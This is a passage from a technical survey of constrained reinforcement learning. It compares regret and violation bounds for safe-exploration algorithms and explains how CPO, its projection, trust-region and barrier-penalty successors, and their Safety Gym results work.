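### Two ways to add up violations

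The usual setting has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The learner doesn't know the rewards, the costs or the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another. Before each episode $k$ it chooses a policy $\pi_k$, runs it once and records what happened. Its *regret* after $K$ episodes is the reward it has lost compared with running the best permitted policy $\pi^*$ from the start:

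$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi_k)\big).$$

There are two ways to total the violations:

$$V_{\text{signed}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad V_{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d,\ 0\big).$$

Suppose the policies alternate between expected costs of 15 and 35 under a limit of 25. Over 1,000 episodes, 500 shortfalls of 10 cancel 500 excesses of 10, so the signed total is 0. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls this error cancellation. The positive total counts only the excesses, so it is 5,000. Later papers often call the signed total "weak" and the positive total "strong".

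Regret can cancel in the same way, because an unsafe policy may earn more than the best permitted one. In the earlier example, a learner that runs the hasty policy every fourth episode and the careful policy otherwise earns 14 on average, as much as the best permitted mixture. After 1,000 episodes, its regret and signed violation are both zero, but the hasty policy has exceeded the limit by 60 in each of 250 episodes, for a total positive violation of 15,000.

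A useful bound grows more slowly than $K$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. If the total grows like $\sqrt{K}$, four times as many episodes halve the average. As Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, a bound on the positive total also limits the number of bad episodes. With a positive total of 5,000, at most 500 policies can have exceeded the limit by 10 or more, whereas a signed total of 5,000 implies no such maximum.

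Both totals, however, use the expected cost of each policy. The policy from the first section, with one very costly episode in ten, has a mean cost within the limit, so it adds nothing to the positive total. These guarantees count every policy whose average cost is too high, but not every costly episode.

### What a multiplier can guarantee

Efroni and colleagues analysed two families of algorithms and obtained a different kind of guarantee for each. Their OptCMDP algorithm keeps a confidence interval around every estimated cost and transition probability. Before each episode, it takes the most favourable values within those intervals and computes the best policy that would meet the limit under those values. It finds this policy by solving a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear.

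This optimism makes the learner try actions it knows little about, and some of them break the limit. But the true cost of a policy can exceed $d$ by at most the error in the estimates, and the error for an action tried $n$ times shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding up $1/\sqrt{k}$ over $K$ episodes gives about $2\sqrt{K}$. Because the argument limits each episode's excess separately, Efroni and colleagues could prove that the sum of the positive excesses grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

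The linear program has a variable for every combination of step, state, action and next state, which makes it very slow in large problems. Efroni and colleagues therefore also studied algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and for these they could limit only the signed total. The multiplier update shows why. Leaving estimation errors aside, each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)$, so a multiplier that starts at zero satisfies

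$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded and $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the signed total grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$. When costs alternate between 15 and 35, the multiplier alternately falls and rises by $10\eta$, so it stays bounded even though half the policies are unsafe. Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weakness lay in the algorithms and that a better proof would not remove it.

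The proofs keep the multiplier bounded by assuming *Slater's condition*, which requires at least one policy to have an expected cost strictly below the limit. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs (2026)* uses the condition this way. If a policy's expected cost is below the limit by a wide margin, a moderate penalty is enough to outweigh the reward gained by exceeding the limit. As that margin shrinks towards zero, the penalty needed can grow without bound.

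### A safe average of unsafe policies

Many proofs for Lagrangian methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Running this mixture means drawing one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. The mixture's expected cost is the average of the $K$ expected costs, so it meets the limit whenever the signed total is zero or less. The policies with costs of 15 and 35 give a mixture with a cost of 25.

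With a single limit, a safe mixture must contain at least one safe policy, but this need not hold with two limits. Suppose both limits are 25, and one policy has costs of 15 and 35 while another has 35 and 15. Each policy breaks one limit, but an even mixture averages 25 on both costs and meets both limits. Even under a single limit, the safe policies in the mixture may earn little reward, as the careful policy does.

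Engineers usually deploy the last policy, so theorists also look for *last-iterate convergence*, in which the current policy's reward approaches the best reward the constraints allow and its violation approaches zero. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs (2026)* stresses that this property concerns the policy returned for deployment, not the whole learning process.

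### Damping the swings

Müller and colleagues found a way to limit the positive total for a multiplier method. They added a term to the Lagrangian,

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how randomly it chooses its actions, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the addition. The learner maximizes over $\pi$ and minimizes over $\lambda$, so the first part favours varied actions and the second favours a small multiplier. Apart from an upper cap, the multiplier update becomes

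$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\tau)\lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The multiplier now loses a small share of its value at every update, so old violations gradually stop affecting it. The entropy term makes the policy shift smoothly between careful and hasty behaviour instead of jumping when the multiplier crosses 0.2. Together, these two changes add the damping that the spring equation in the previous section lacked, so the swings die out.

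The friction also introduces an error, because the new update settles only where $J_C(\pi) - d = \tau\lambda$, which is slightly above the limit if the agent needs any penalty. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this excess but weakens the damping. Müller and colleagues balanced the two by making $\tau$ proportional to $K^{-1/7}$, and proved that both regret and positive violation grow no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. At that rate, halving the average violation takes more than 15,000 times as many episodes. The bound mattered because it was the first to show that an efficient multiplier method need not keep breaking the limit indefinitely.

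Müller and colleagues also tested the method on a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary multiplier method kept swinging across the limit. A larger learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller, while the added terms damped them. The ordinary method did better when measured by the signed total. They chose the settings by experiment because those from the theorem would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit.

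Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, brought both strong regret and violation down to $\sqrt{K}$ by replacing the gradually updated multiplier with one that takes only two values. It is zero when the optimistic estimate of a policy's cost is within the limit, and $(H+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraints. The high value is large enough that a policy gains nothing by breaking the limit, and the penalty takes effect at once. Since the penalized reward can jump from one episode to the next, they paired the multiplier with a learning algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily. The designer has to supply $\rho$, which is usually unknown. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025)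 reaches $\sqrt{K}$ for regret and positive violation even if no strictly safe policy exists.

Another approach is to train with a stricter limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) replaces $d$ with $d - \epsilon_k$, where the margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. These margins add up to about $\sqrt{K}$, enough to offset the accumulated errors, so the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. But this total is signed, so cautious later episodes can still cancel out dangerous early ones.

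Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, obtained a similar result for the positive total. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines a shrinking margin with the damping terms of Müller and colleagues. The margin has to cover the remaining error in each episode, since a surplus in one episode no longer offsets a violation in another. They proved that the error falls at least as fast as $k^{-1/6}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and made the margin shrink at that rate. After an initial phase, the remaining violations add up to almost nothing, and the last policy converges too. The margin reduces reward, however. Margins of $k^{-1/6}$ add up to about $K^{5/6}$, and regret grows at that rate.

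A "near-constant" violation bound can still be large, because the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial phase whose length grows steeply with the size of the problem. In experiments with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero while two other multiplier methods oscillated. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ in these runs because the theoretical margin was too conservative. The results therefore support combining damping with a small margin more than they support the theorem's schedule.

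### Zero violation requires a safe start

No algorithm can guarantee safety from the first episode without knowing something in advance. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25 and there are two actions, left and right. In one world, left costs 100 and right costs 0, and in another the costs are reversed, so each world has a perfectly safe policy. A learner without data must use the same first policy in both worlds. If it goes left with probability $p$, its expected cost is $100p$ in the first world and $100(1-p)$ in the second. These add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more, and the learner breaks the limit in that world.

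Liu and colleagues therefore gave their OptPess-LP algorithm a strictly safe policy and its expected cost. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs, adding the uncertainty to each cost estimate. It runs only the safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. If the true cost is 5 and the limit is 25, the midpoint is 15. After that, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. Liu and colleagues proved that no policy used in training has an expected cost above the limit, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired. Regret still grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

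A policy exactly at the limit would not do, because a learner needs some spare allowance to try anything new. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build on an algorithm called S-OPS in which this is easy to see. At the start of each episode, S-OPS chooses at random between the known safe policy and a new candidate. If the safe policy costs at most $\beta$ and the candidate at most $w$, with $w$ above the limit, the candidate's chance is

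$$\frac{d-\beta}{w-\beta}.$$

If the limit is 25 and the safe policy's cost is 5, the candidate runs in about 2 percent of episodes at first, when there are no data about it and $w$ is at its maximum of 1,000. Once data have lowered $w$ to 85, it runs in a quarter of them. If the safe policy's cost is 24, the candidate initially runs in only about 0.1 percent of episodes, so learning is slower.

To shorten this phase, Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS first searches for a policy with a larger margin while staying within the limit. Its regret grows like $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(m\rho)$, where $m$ is the initial policy's margin and $\rho$ is the largest possible margin. They proved that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better, except in logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the CMDP. An initial policy with a small margin therefore causes a one-time loss but doesn't slow down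 the rest of training.

Zero violation here can also include unsafe episodes, because Zuo and Stradi count the expected cost over the random choice of policy. In an episode where the candidate runs, the robot may spend all 1,000 steps in hazards. The learner that ran the hasty policy in every fourth episode had a positive violation of 15,000. If it instead chose that policy with a probability of one quarter in each episode, its positive violation would be zero, although the robot would enter hazards just as often on average.

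The table gives growth rates in $K$ only, without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Type of total | Assumption about safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Positive | One exists |
| Efroni and colleagues, multiplier | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Signed | A strictly safe one exists |
| Liu and colleagues, multiplier with margin | $\sqrt{K}$ | Constant | Signed | The cost of a strictly safe one is known |
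| Müller and colleagues | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | Positive | A strictly safe one exists |
| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Positive | The largest margin is known |
| Zuo and colleagues, FlexDOME | $K^{5/6}$ | Constant | Positive | A strictly safe one exists |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | $\sqrt{K}$ | 0 | Positive | A strictly safe one is known |
| Zuo and Stradi, MA-OPS | $\sqrt{K}$ | 0 | Positive | A strictly safe one is known |

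### From tables to neural networks

All the algorithms in the table count how often the learner has tried each action in each state, and their confidence intervals depend on those counts. A Safety Gym robot reads continuous sensor values and almost never meets the same state twice, so every count would stay at zero or one. Dividing the readings into a grid would produce a huge number of states, and the bounds grow with that number. Liu and colleagues restate the bound for OptCMDP as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$. Even with only 100 states, 10 actions and 1,000 steps per episode, and with constants ignored, the bound is smaller than the largest possible violation only after about ten trillion episodes. Such bounds cover the worst case, and the algorithms may do much better in practice, but the proof does not guarantee that they will.

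Some newer proofs replace the table with a *linear CMDP*, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of a list of features. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs (2026)* achieves $\sqrt{K}$ for both regret and positive violation in this setting, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. But the learner must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, including the values for actions it did not take. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs (2025)* addresses safety in every episode. In simpler decision problems, the learner can explore around a known safe action. According to the paper, this technique doesn't carry over directly because the constraint applies to whole policies, which may be nonlinear functions of the features.

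Linear CMDPs usually require the designer to know the right features, whereas a neural network learns its own during training. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs (2026)* lets the algorithm learn the features, but regret then grows like $K^{3/4}$. The bound also grows with the number of actions, so it doesn't cover continuous motor commands.

The tabular methods can also update the action probabilities in one state without changing those in any other state. A network shares its parameters across states, so an update that makes the robot more careful near one hazard may make it less careful near another.

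A known safe policy is sometimes the easiest requirement to meet. If the hazards are fixed, a robot that stands still on free floor has zero cost and the largest possible margin. A car in moving traffic can't guarantee safety by stopping. A network with random initial weights has no known upper bound on its cost.

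## Constrained Policy Optimization, which predicts the cost of its next policy

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within or near the cost limit, even when the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters. Before each update, CPO predicts the average cost of the next policy and looks for an update that keeps it within the limit. A Lagrangian method runs the new policy first and then adjusts its penalty. CPO's protection depends on how accurate its predictions are, and in Safety Gym they were not accurate enough.

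### Predicting cost from old data

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* of an action. Let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the expected discounted cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the current policy $\pi_k$. Let $V_C(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from $s$ if $\pi_k$ chooses the first action too. The cost advantage is $A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s)$.

Suppose a robot faces a hazard. Driving ahead has a cost advantage of 3, and turning away has a cost advantage of −1. The current policy drives ahead a quarter of the time, so its average advantage is 0, as it is for any policy averaged over its own actions. A candidate policy that drives ahead half the time has an average advantage of 1, so each visit to this state adds 1 to the expected cost.

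Let $\bar{A}_C(s)$ be the candidate's average cost advantage in state $s$, which is 1 in the example. Adding up these averages over all states, weighted by the time spent in each, gives the exact difference in cost between the two policies:

$$J_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi_k) = \sum_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{A}_C(s).$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ is the share of time, after discounting, that the candidate $\pi$ spends in each state. Nobody knows this share, because the candidate has never run. CPO uses the current policy's share instead, which gives the *surrogate cost*:

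$$\hat{J}_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi_k) + \sum_s \frac{d^{\pi_k}(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{A}_C(s).$$

The recorded actions also come from the current policy, so the algorithm weights each one by the candidate policy's probability of choosing it divided by the current policy's. In the example, each case of driving on gets a weight of 2 and each turn gets a weight of 2/3.

If the current policy has a cost of 22 and faces a hazard twice per episode, the surrogate cost of the candidate is 24, which is within a limit of 25. But a robot that drives on more often may also face hazards more often. If the candidate faces one four times per episode, its true cost is 26. The surrogate underestimates this cost because it is calculated over the states that the current policy visits.

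This error is small if the two policies are similar, so CPO also keeps each update within a trust region. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their action probabilities move apart. The update is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{J}_C(\pi)\le d,\quad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

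where $A_R$ is the corresponding advantage for reward, averaged over the current policy's states and the candidate's actions, and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. Without the cost constraint, this is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older method that ignores safety.

The bar over $D$ denotes an average over states, so the policy can change a lot in a state it rarely visits. Raising the probability in the example from a quarter to a half gives a divergence of 0.14, which is 14 times a typical $\delta$ of 0.01. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, two visits make up 2 percent of the discounted time. If nothing else changes, the average divergence is 0.003, so the robot can double its chance of driving into the hazard while the policy stays within the trust region.

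### Computing the step

Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO approximates it. Near the current policy, the reward and the cost change almost in proportion to the parameter change $x$, and the divergence grows with its square:

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0,\quad \tfrac12 x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ hold the slopes of reward and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. With one constraint, a formula gives the solution. The size of $H$ is a practical difficulty. The network that Achiam and colleagues trained for a humanoid robot has about 9,000 parameters, so its $H$ has about 81 million entries. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves the necessary equations step by step without inverting $H$, but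 *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still lists this computation as a drawback of CPO and its successors.

What CPO does depends on how far the policy is from the limit. The most that one step can change the predicted cost is $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$. Suppose this is 8 and the limit is 25:

- If the current cost is below 17, no step in the trust region can reach the limit, so CPO ignores cost and takes an ordinary TRPO step.
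- If the cost is between 17 and 33, CPO looks for the step that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below 25. A policy with a cost of 30 must therefore lower it by at least 5.
- If the cost is above 33, no step in the trust region leads back to the limit. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows. A policy with a cost of 60 needs four such steps, to 52, 44, 36 and 28, before it can pursue reward again.

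Since the straight-line approximations may be wrong, CPO then runs a *line search*. It tries the full step and shortens it until the surrogate cost and the divergence, calculated without the approximations, are within their limits. This check uses the same recorded data as the prediction, so it can't detect unrepresentative data.

CPO also calculates a multiplier for the cost, but does so from scratch at every update, so the multiplier never lags behind the policy as it does in Lagrangian training.

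### What the bound allows

Achiam and colleagues proved that if a policy $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the exact update, its expected discounted cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

As before, $d$ is the cost limit, $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The term $\sqrt{2\delta}$ reflects how much the action probabilities can change. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because a single changed action can alter all the states that follow, and the other because the resulting costs add up over the episode.

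With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{0.1414\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.0001}\approx 140.$$

Under a limit of 25, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the next policy's cost is at most 165. If each step costs at most 1, even a robot that never leaves a hazard has a discounted cost of only 100, so the guarantee excludes no policy at these settings. Achiam and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which raises the excess to about 563, while the highest possible cost is 200. The assumed $\epsilon_C$ of 0.1 is also too low for the hazard example, where it is at least 1 and the excess is at least ten times larger.

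A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but only slowly. Reducing the excess from 140 to 2.5 with the same $\epsilon_C$ would require a $\delta$ about 3,100 times smaller and steps about 56 times shorter. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit if it starts from a safe policy and the estimates are exact. That update adds the possible error to the predicted cost, which makes the steps very small when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so they used the trust region instead.

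The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller. It still explains why the surrogate is reasonable for small steps, but experiments are needed to determine whether CPO keeps to a limit in practice.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward by running around a circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. They used a simple point robot and a four-legged "ant" for both tasks, and a humanoid for Circle only. For comparison, they trained a Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region.

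CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five combinations and kept it there. With the point robot, it followed the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost was acceptable until the ant learned to run, around iteration 350, and then rose sharply because the multiplier did not adapt quickly enough to the new behaviour. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but greatly reduced its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to choose. In Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 on cost produced very unsafe policies, while a weight of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn reward.

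In every combination of robot and task except Point-Gather, Achiam and colleagues helped CPO by adding a safety margin through *cost shaping*. They added to the cost a small network's prediction of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point robot, 20 for the others). Their main learning curves show this inflated cost, so the true cost was lower than plotted. Without the margin, CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

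The point robot's tasks also provided many more episodes per update. Point-Gather and Humanoid-Circle both used 50,000 steps per update, but Point-Gather's 15-step episodes gave about 3,300 episodes, while Humanoid-Circle's 1,000-step episodes gave only 50. If costs vary equally between episodes in both tasks, the average over 3,300 episodes has about one-eighth the sampling error of the average over 50. The near-perfect results with the point robot may therefore be due as much to the amount of data as to the robot's simplicity.

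### Why CPO did worse in Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested CPO on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, running it three times in each. The table gives the results as percentages of ordinary PPO's.

| Algorithm | Return | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
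| TRPO, no constraint | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |

CPO earned more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian, but its final excess over the limit was about 33 times as large, and still around half that of unconstrained TRPO. Ray and colleagues called the result surprising. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so the higher return does not count in CPO's favour.

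TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same kind of trust region, so the trust region alone can't explain the difference. CPO's treatment of cost is the more likely cause. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) attributes CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit to noisy estimates of cost advantages and to a constraint that has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. In the example with a limit of 25, CPO maximizes reward without regard to cost until the cost reaches 17, then targets exactly 25, where a small error causes a violation.

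Errors that are always in the same direction do more lasting harm. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and every update leaves the cost 5 higher than CPO predicted. If the policy has a cost of 30, CPO chooses an update that it predicts will reduce the cost by 5, but the cost stays the same. This can repeat at every update, leaving the cost at 30 indefinitely. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier would keep growing while the cost was above 25 and would eventually outweigh the error. CPO recalculates its multiplier at each update, so the multiplier doesn't build up from past violations.

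The advantage estimates can produce this kind of error. In the original experiments with the more complex robots, one setting of the estimator overstated how sensitive the cost was to parameter changes. CPO then made changes too small to keep the cost down, and Achiam and colleagues had to find a better setting by trial and error. Safety Gym's random layouts also add noise to all of these estimates. Ray and colleagues' limit applies to undiscounted cost, whereas CPO's bound applies to discounted cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 25 hazard steps spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps have a discounted cost of only about 2.5.

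CPO also has trouble with unsafe starting policies. A network with random weights may begin far above the cost limit, and CPO then has to rely on recovery steps, which make no progress on the task and can each lower the cost by only a limited amount. Later methods changed this part of CPO first.

### Projecting back to the limit

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. The first step is an ordinary TRPO step that ignores cost and leads to an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$. The second step moves to the nearest policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit:

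$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ D(\pi,\pi_{k+1/2}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{J}_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The distance $D$ is either the KL divergence or the Euclidean distance between the parameters. If the intermediate policy meets the limit, the second step leaves it unchanged. Since the trust region applies only to the first step, the second can always bring the predicted cost back to the limit. The method therefore needs no separate recovery step and keeps optimizing reward while it lowers the cost.

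In exchange, it gives up some control over the size of the update. Yang and colleagues proved the same bound as for CPO when the current policy is safe. When the policy is unsafe, $\delta$ in the bound becomes $\delta + v^2/(2b^{\top}H^{-1}b)$, where $v$ is the current excess. In the earlier example, where a trust region step could change the cost by at most 8, a policy with a cost of 60 has an excess of 35. That excess makes the effective trust region about 20 times as large and the excess allowed by the bound about 4.5 times as large. The projection is predicted to return the cost to the limit in one step, but the prediction is least reliable for steps this long.

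Even so, Projection-Based CPO worked well in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which covered Circle, Gather and two traffic simulations. In one of the simulations, the agent controls traffic lights, and no light may stay red for more than seven seconds at a time. Averaged over the tasks, the method had 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15 percent more reward than the best existing methods. At equal reward, its cumulative violation was 66 times lower than CPO's in Point-Circle and 15 times lower in Point-Gather.

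Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO followed the limit almost exactly on these same two tasks. The trust region probably explains part of the discrepancy. Yang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0001 for all methods, a hundredth of the original value, which makes each of CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter. The trust region does not restrict the projection, so the smaller $\delta$ slows CPO's return to safety much more than the projection method's.

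Using the distance between parameters kept the cost within the limit more reliably than using the KL divergence, but the reward fluctuated in three tasks. The KL divergence gave steadier gains in reward.

### A trust region that narrows near the limit

Milosevic and colleagues built the cost limit into the trust region itself. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), replaces CPO's two constraints with one:

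$$\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) + \beta\Big[a - (m-a)\ln\frac{m}{m-a}\Big] \le \delta.$$

Here $m = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ is the margin left below the limit, $a$ is the predicted rise in cost, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is. If the predicted rise is larger than the margin, the method treats the left-hand side as infinite, which rules out the update. For small changes, the bracket is roughly $a^2/(2m)$, so the largest permitted rise is about $\sqrt{2\delta m/\beta}$, which halves when the margin shrinks to a quarter of its size.

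The limit doesn't affect a CPO update until one step could cross it, but in C-TRPO any change in cost uses up part of $\delta$. The policy therefore tends to turn and move alongside the limit rather than straight toward it. C-TRPO turns into CPO as $\beta$ approaches zero. The $\beta$ term resembles a barrier penalty, but it restricts the step without changing the objective, so the best safe policy stays the same.

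Milosevic and colleagues proved that, with exact cost values and infinitely small steps, a policy that starts safe stays safe and converges to the best safe policy. For steps of ordinary size, they obtained a bound like CPO's that depends only on the part of $\delta$ the cost term does not use. If the cost term takes three-quarters of $\delta$, the excess of 140 falls to 70, still far above a limit of 25.

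Estimation errors can still push the policy over the limit, so C-TRPO keeps CPO's recovery step but makes it last longer. After a violation, it lowers the cost until the estimate is below 80 percent of the limit (20 for a limit of 25), then resumes maximizing reward. If it resumed as soon as the policy got back to the limit, the policy would have almost no margin and could get stuck there.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of ten million steps each. They measured safety during training by summing the amounts by which cost exceeded the limit. On average over the tasks, C-TRPO ended within the limit, unlike CPO, and C-TRPO's return was close to that of the best methods. It also had much less total violation than the other methods with high returns. Projection-Based CPO had about as little violation as C-TRPO but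 behaved more conservatively. P3O, a penalty method, had even less violation, but it stayed far below the limit and earned less reward.

Milosevic and colleagues removed the new trust region and the longer recovery separately and found that each had helped reduce violations. Raising $\beta$ above 1 began to reduce the return, partly because the cost term is noisier than the KL divergence, so C-TRPO still depends on good cost estimates.

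### Approaching safety in smaller steps

Projection-Based CPO is designed to return an unsafe policy to the limit in a single update, whereas C-TRPO uses a series of limited steps. Belouadah and colleagues argue that aiming exactly for the limit in one update can be too aggressive when the gradient estimates are noisy, and that removing only a fraction of the excess each time is better.

Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also favour gradual improvement over direct projection. Their method first looks for a better policy without requiring it to be a neural network. This policy may not meet the limit, but it is guaranteed to move towards the set of safe policies. The method then trains the network to imitate it. They report that this makes training more stable, especially early on, when the agent has not yet learned where the limits are. The simplest version of the method performed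 as well as or better than carefully tuned competitors.

A gradual approach is slow. If the limit were 25 and each update removed a fifth of the excess, a cost of 60 would fall to 53, then 47.4, and would take 16 updates to come within 1 of the limit. Mattick and colleagues prove that such methods converge to the safe set, but every policy that collects data on the way there still exceeds the limit.

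## Penalties before and after the limit in Proactive CPO and CSPO

The methods in the previous section limit how far each update can go. Other methods instead change the penalty on cost to make up for the delay in ordinary Lagrangian training. For example, Proactive CPO, first released in August 2025, increases the penalty as a policy's cost approaches the limit. CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization), from 2026, adds a correction once the cost exceeds the limit. Below, $g = J_C(\pi) - d$ is the excess cost, which is negative while the policy is safe.

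### What a barrier costs in reward

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, introduced barrier penalties to this field (a different Liu led the work on OptPess-LP). Their method, Interior-point Policy Optimization, adds a logarithm to the objective of PPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\ L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\ln\big(-g(\pi)\big).$$

As $g$ rises towards zero, the logarithm falls without bound, so the penalty becomes overwhelming just before the limit. The slope of this term gives the weight that the barrier puts on cost, which works as an implied Lagrange multiplier:

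$$\lambda_{\text{implied}} = -\frac{1}{t\,g}.$$

In the earlier example of the careful and the hasty policy, each extra unit of cost brings 0.2 units of reward, so the barrier stops the policy where the implied multiplier equals 0.2, at a cost $5/t$ below the limit. With a limit of 25 and $t = 1$, the policy settles at a cost of 20 and gives up 1 unit of reward compared with the best permitted mixture. With $t = 10$, it settles at 24.5 and gives up 0.1. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, the barrier does not accumulate past violations, so with tiny steps and exact measurements the cost rises to its stopping point and stays there instead of swinging around the limit.

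The reward lost in the example is exactly $1/t$. Liu and colleagues proved that with $m$ constraints the loss is at most $m/t$, provided the optimal policy lies strictly inside the limits. The proof treats a point where the slope is zero as an optimum, which is valid for convex problems but not for neural networks in general. The bound also applies only to the objective of a single update, not to the reward lost by the finished policy. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that a larger $t$ gave higher reward and cost but slowed convergence, and they suggest a binary search for a good value.

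Over ten runs per task, the barrier method ended with more reward and less cost than CPO on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a running robot with a speed limit. CPO converged faster but stopped improving once it met the limit. The Lagrangian baseline eventually matched the barrier method on Point-Gather, though its results varied widely during training. On Point-Circle, where its initial multiplier and learning rate were both 0.01, the baseline performed worst of all the methods.

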